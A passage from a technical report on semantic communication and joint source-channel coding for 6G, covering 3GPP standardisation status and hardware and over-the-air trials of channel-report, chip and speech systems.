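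Channel reports avoid most of the problems in this section, which probably explains why JSCC reached 3GPP through them. The radio both produces the report and measures the link, so nothing has to cross a layer boundary. The reports don't pass through the encryption that protects users' data. A small error in a report has little effect on how well the base station aims its signal. But the base station could act on a badly damaged report, so the moderator's summary proposed studying whether to add an explicit reliability check.

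For AI inference, the work on tokens is more relevant. RAN1 was considering a traffic model that would include the size of tokens, their deadlines and their differing importance. The two companies' proposals would let the radio recognize tokens and identify which ones contain errors, so it could resend the important ones first. The moderator was doubtful about a separate study and noted that the AI models belong to the application layer.

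The schedule also means that, as of December 2026, there is no 6G radio specification that could include semantic communication. According to Ofinno, the 6G radio study began in August 2025, was about one-third complete in March 2026 and has a target date of May 2027. Microwave Journal reports that 3GPP has approved a first, smaller study of usage scenarios and requirements.

### Tests on real hardware

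Hardware tests show that joint coding can work outside simulations. Zhong, Ma and colleagues built a joint code from LDPC codes on a reconfigurable chip in *Joint Source-Channel Coding System for 6G Communication* (2023). They replaced 32-bit floating-point numbers with 6-bit ones, which made the decoder small enough for the chip. This was a laboratory prototype, not a field trial.

In *CSI Feedback via Joint Source-Channel Coding and Modulation*, Jiang and Kim ran an over-the-air test of JSCM for channel reports in a 100-square-metre office. They took measurements at ten positions during working hours, some with one or two walls in the way. The conventional system used the same neural network architecture and the same amount of transmission, a closer match than in many of the earlier comparisons. JSCM reconstructed the reports more accurately at every SNR from 3 to 18 dB, and its advantage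 grew as the SNR fell.

Like Khosravirad's code, Jiang and Kim's system puts the most important information first and drops the rest when airtime is short. It also addresses a problem that simulations often ignore: trained encoders tend to produce signals with high peaks, which distort in a phone's power amplifier. The system reshapes the signal so that its peaks are about 6.5 dB above the average power, roughly 1.5 dB more than QPSK, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

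Jiang, Yu and colleagues tested their speech system in a 5G simulation and with software-controlled radios in the Bluetooth band. It produced speech of similar quality to a conventional system's with about 10 dB less signal, or a tenth of the transmit power. That would roughly triple the range with no obstacles, and might double it in a city, where signals weaken faster with distance. The tests measured how good the speech sounds to a listener, so they don't show whether a speech recogniser would get the same words.

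The longest-distance trial is also the hardest to assess. Zhang reports that in 2024 the team used semantic communication to send speech over shortwave radio from Beijing to Xi'an, about 1,200 kilometres. Zhang says the work showed that 4G and 5G links could reach 6G transmission capability, but gives no data rate, signal strength or speech quality. The distance alone proves little, because ordinary shortwave radio has long carried voices thousands of kilometres by reflecting signals off the upper atmosphere.
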